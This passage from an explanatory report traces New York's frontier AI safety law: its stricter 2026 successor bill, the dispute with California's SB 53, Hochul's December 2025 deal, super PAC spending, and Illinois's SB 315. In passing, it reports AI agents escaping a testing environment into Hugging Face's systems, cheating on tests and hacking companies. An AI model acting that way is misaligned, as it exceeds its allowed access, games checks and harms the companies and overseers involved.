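The fines would be much higher too. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reports penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Fines for a first violation could reach the June bill's $10 million maximum in ten days, and a company would profit little from ignoring a rule for months.

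State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, much as the outside auditors in Bores's early drafts would have. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that such evaluations matter, citing a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said the outside researchers who investigated had only limited access to company information and a few days to work.

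Gounardes presented the bill as a response to this kind of news and said it was "time to rein in the AI arms race". Neither StateScoop nor BKReader names Bores as a sponsor. On September 3, he had joined Gounardes and legislators from California and Illinois in a statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), which was based on reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. The statement came almost two months before the bill appeared, so it does not endorse these provisions.

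On November 2 the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. New York's two-year legislative session runs through the end of 2026, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January. It would then need Hochul's signature.

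## The dispute over a single standard and the December 2025 deal

Opponents of the June bill attacked particular provisions and also objected to any bill that differed from California's. They argued that a second state with its own rules for frontier models would start a patchwork of state laws, and that New York should copy SB 53 or pass nothing.

### The case for identical laws

A frontier developer usually offers the same model in every state. If two states define "incident" or "large developer" differently, the company's lawyers have to check everything against both definitions, which makes nobody safer unless one definition is better. The legal work grows with each state that writes its own version.

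Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, said in WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill* that every major tech company is in both New York and California, so a shared text would be "a de facto national standard" even if Congress did nothing. She also said in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* that California had more or less settled its framework and was already putting it into effect.

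The weakness of this argument is that an exact copy of California's law would add very little. As Lapowsky noted in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, large developers already had to publish frameworks and report incidents under that law. Repeating those duties would mainly let New York's attorney general enforce them too. A second enforcer would help if the first were slow or short of staff, but that is a modest gain for a bill meant to do more.

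### Bores's replies

In the fall of 2025, Bores told Tech Brew that a patchwork of state laws was a real concern and that having 50 different sets of rules forever would be bad. He thought a federal law would be best for many of these issues, but none existed, and he told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists".

He also argued that states are better placed to experiment. They try out policies, the bad ones fade away, and the best may become federal law. He told Tech Brew that Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774, and that the state regularly lets laws expire, renews them and changes them. He would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years.

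The figures show only that New York legislates often. The RAISE Act's own history is better evidence that the state often corrects its mistakes. New York rewrote the act within about three months of the signing, and Gounardes introduced a much stricter version before the first one had taken effect.

The idea of states as laboratories fits frontier AI less well than it fits school funding. A developer is likely to run one safety program for the whole country, so no one could compare outcomes in New York with outcomes in California. States can still learn whether a rule is workable, but only if their laws differ.

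On the day Newsom signed SB 53, however, Bores had used almost the same phrase as Samuels. In *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, Gounardes and Bores (2025) wrote that California and New York could create "a new, de facto national standard". Anyone who wanted New York to adopt California's text could cite that statement against them.

The statement asked Hochul to sign the RAISE Act, which was still the June bill, and did not ask for identical laws. The two positions are compatible if the national standard is whatever the stricter state requires, since a company operating in both states has to meet the stricter requirement. On this view, both sides expected a single standard and disagreed about how strict it should be.

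But the sponsors' statement stressed what the two bills had in common and did not mention the release ban or the larger fines. That made the RAISE Act look moderate in September, but it made the sponsors' case harder in December, when they had to argue that the differences mattered. Bores told WSHU that month that California's law was a "good first step that states should build upon".

### Opponents and supporters

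The opponents wanted different things. NetChoice, a technology trade association, asked for a veto. In *Gov. Hochul Should VETO the RAISE Act*, it cited the patchwork, but also objected that the bill would punish developers for what criminals do with their tools and raise First Amendment concerns by compelling speech. Copying California would not have resolved the speech objection, because SB 53 also requires companies to publish information. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, also asked Hochul for a veto, saying the bill had no clear rationale or demonstrated urgency.

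The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was particularly active against the bill, according to Transformer. By early October 2025 it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year and, since the start of June, had spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Its Google ads on the RAISE Act cost almost $60,000 and appeared more than 6 million times. Alphabet and Meta also concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

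Leading the Future, a super PAC, had far more money. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). In November it named Bores as its first target. In the second week of December, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision, it released its first ad against him, which attacked the RAISE Act as part of a "chaotic patchwork".

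Bores told Transformer that some of his loudest critics, venture capital groups in California, had chosen not to comment on his drafts.

His supporters included labor groups, some startups and investors, Encode AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. On December 12 more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill and published the letter. Some of the parents had lost children to harms from chatbots and social media. The June bill would not have covered most such cases, since its threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries, so the parents' experience was stronger evidence of what happens when the state leaves a technology alone than of the bill's merits.

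Supporters often cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers backed the bill and 8 percent opposed it. Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online in May 2025, and its head published the results on June 9, three days before the legislature voted. The article (Shelter 2025, *NEW POLL*) is labeled "sponsored content" and does not name the survey's funder.

The breakdown by race also looks odd. Support of 90 percent among white voters, 97 percent among Black voters and 79 percent among Hispanic voters would normally average above 84 percent, unless support among everyone else was much lower. More importantly, the poll came months before SB 53 became law, so although it suggests that voters liked the idea of regulating dangerous AI models, it can't show that they preferred New York's version to California's.

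### December 2025

Hochul sent her draft to the legislature on Tuesday, December 9, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. It replaced the whole June bill with California's text. The early reports relied on unnamed sources, but City & State soon obtained a copy, and Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) describes one that its reporters viewed on December 11.

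An unnamed source told Lapowsky that the draft would turn a law that was "always meant to be a floor" into a ceiling. Bores later used similar words, but he would not discuss the draft during the talks, telling City & State only that the RAISE Act was "critical legislation to set the rules of the road for AI", while Gounardes compared the act to putting seat belts in a Lamborghini.

Lapowsky's sources also said that the draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked in negotiations, and that the group had preferred some of the June bill's wording. Tech:NYC declined to comment, and in its public statements it favored California's framework.

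For several days the two sides appeared stuck. Three unnamed people told City & State that legislators had received the draft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and would not accept a plain copy of California's SB 53, which made a veto look likely. But the veto threat was weaker than usual, because developers already had to obey SB 53 and the sponsors would lose little by refusing a copy of it.

On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and restricted some federal funding, including broadband money, for states that did not comply with a national framework. Trump said at the signing that China's centralized system gave it an advantage, while the United States "has to get 50 different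 approvals from 50 different states", Fox News reported.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, although WSHU described this order as preempting the states. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) argue that preemption would most likely have to come from Congress. They also note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as a burdensome law, but the published version did not. That gave Hochul a reason to stay close to California's text if she wanted to avoid a lawsuit. She acknowledged that the order was part of her thinking, but said it would be "devastating" if Washington stopped governors from protecting their citizens.

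The two sides reached a deal in the last week before the deadline. California's text remained the base, but the sponsors won back the 72-hour reporting requirement and gained a new state office. They also won some wording changes, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. A developer's safety plan must now describe "in detail" how the developer will handle each risk, while Hochul's draft required only a description of how the developer would approach them.

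Hochul signed the June bill on December 19 on the understanding that the legislature would replace its text. The chapter amendment followed in January 2026, and she signed it in March, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. Bores said on the day of the first signing that the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the deal because it aligned New York "largely" with California.

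OpenAI and Anthropic also praised the law after Hochul signed it. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that both companies told The New York Times it was good to have similar laws in two large states. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination "a big step in the right direction", though the company still preferred a federal standard.

The two companies' views of the June bill are less clear. Bores said he had consulted both while drafting it, and that the industry refused to accept outside audits, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. By the time the companies praised the law, its text was nearly the same as California's, so their praise does not show that they would have accepted the version the legislature passed.

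### Whether the super PAC influenced Hochul

One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources said of the governor's draft, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Hochul was running for reelection in 2026, and the ad against Bores appeared the same week as her draft, more than six months before his primary. The timing suggests a connection, but the source was guessing, and no one has produced a document or a named witness to support the theory.

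Bores made a narrower claim under his own name, about what the super PAC intended. In a remark to Rolling Stone that Fox News quoted, he said he had taken the campaign against him as "a message to the governor", meant to make her fear she would be next. Fox News went further than the quotation by reporting it as Bores's explanation for the rewrite.

Bores held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign, Lapowsky reported. Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill and supported Leading the Future, also held fundraisers for her, according to David Dayen of The American Prospect. Dayen's unnamed sources suggested that Hochul had delayed acting on the bill to collect from both camps, which is also unproven. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions", but did not address whether Hochul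 feared attack ads.

More ordinary explanations include Hochul's objection, in her approval message, that the bill lacked specificity, and the federal order she had to consider. She also conceded on the reporting deadline while the super PAC was still running ads, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it had frightened her into giving in. Lobbying probably affected the outcome, since her draft gave the industry most of what it had publicly asked for, but the evidence doesn't show how much was due to fear of one super PAC and how much to months of ordinary persuasion.

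### The 2026 congressional primary

Bores lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District on June 23, 2026. Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won with 39 percent of the vote to Bores's 35 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*.

Rogelberg reports in Fortune that super PACs favoring AI safety rules spent $19 million to support Bores, and that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Anthropic backed one of the groups supporting him, Public First Action. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* puts spending for Bores at about $13 million, but it counts only the Public First network. Leading the Future spent more than 20 times as much in this district as the American Innovators Network had spent on its New York lobbying and advertising by October 2025.

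The result is very weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act, because Lasher had co-sponsored it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he also supported a moratorium on building data centers. In his victory speech, he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. A voter who wanted strict AI laws could reasonably have chosen either man.

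Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Hochul and the retiring incumbent, Jerry Nadler, endorsed him, and a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on his behalf. Voters may not have been thinking about AI much, either. In a national survey by Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin may be partly right, but he was an ally, and the attacks also drew $19 million of spending in Bores's support, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from backlash and how much from advertising.

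The race may matter more for its effect on other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, the founder of Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that each side was partly sending a signal. He said one side was threatening legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input, and the other was promising to support those who lead on regulation. Bores's defeat doesn't undercut either signal, since a legislator could see in it either the danger of being targeted or the amount of help Bores received.

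### Whether SB 53 became a ceiling

In February 2026 Phillips-Robins and Singer judged that the many conflicting state laws people had feared on frontier AI had not appeared. New York had copied most of California's definitions and duties, and legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced bills that overlapped with SB 53. This supports Tech:NYC's prediction that a shared text would spread. It is less reassuring for Bores, because New York avoided a conflict mainly by dropping the provisions that would have caused one.

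On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which went further than either state's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it uses the same definition of a frontier model and the same $500 million revenue threshold as the two earlier laws, combines features of both, and adds an annual audit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended law) | Illinois (SB 315) |
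|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Release ban | No | No | No |

Within seven months of the deal, Illinois took the shorter deadline, the higher fine for repeat violations and the registration rule from New York. If New York had adopted Hochul's draft unchanged, Illinois would have had no such model for these provisions, though its legislators might have thought of them anyway. Illinois's borrowing is the best evidence for Bores's claim that states improve on each other's laws.

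The Illinois audit requirement particularly vindicates Bores, who had wanted one in his own bill and dropped it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York passed an audit requirement and then removed it in negotiations, but the requirement was already out of the bill before the June 2025 vote. NetChoice and Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois requirement as premature. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House unanimously. So in 2026 at least two leading developers were willing to back a law with an audit requirement, which by Bores's account the industry had refused a year or so earlier.

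Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes three states using a common template, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), describes an "emerging patchwork". The definitions are close enough that a company can use much the same framework and incident report in all three states. It still faces separate filings and fees, and the Illinois audit is a real additional cost. But if the company follows one framework nationwide, the audit will also check practices that protect people in New York and California. The sponsors' September statement had implied that a stricter state could have this kind of effect.

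States have therefore gone beyond SB 53 on how quickly companies must report and on who checks their work, but none has yet forbidden the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. The Illinois auditor will check only whether a company followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could pass such an audit and still release something risky.
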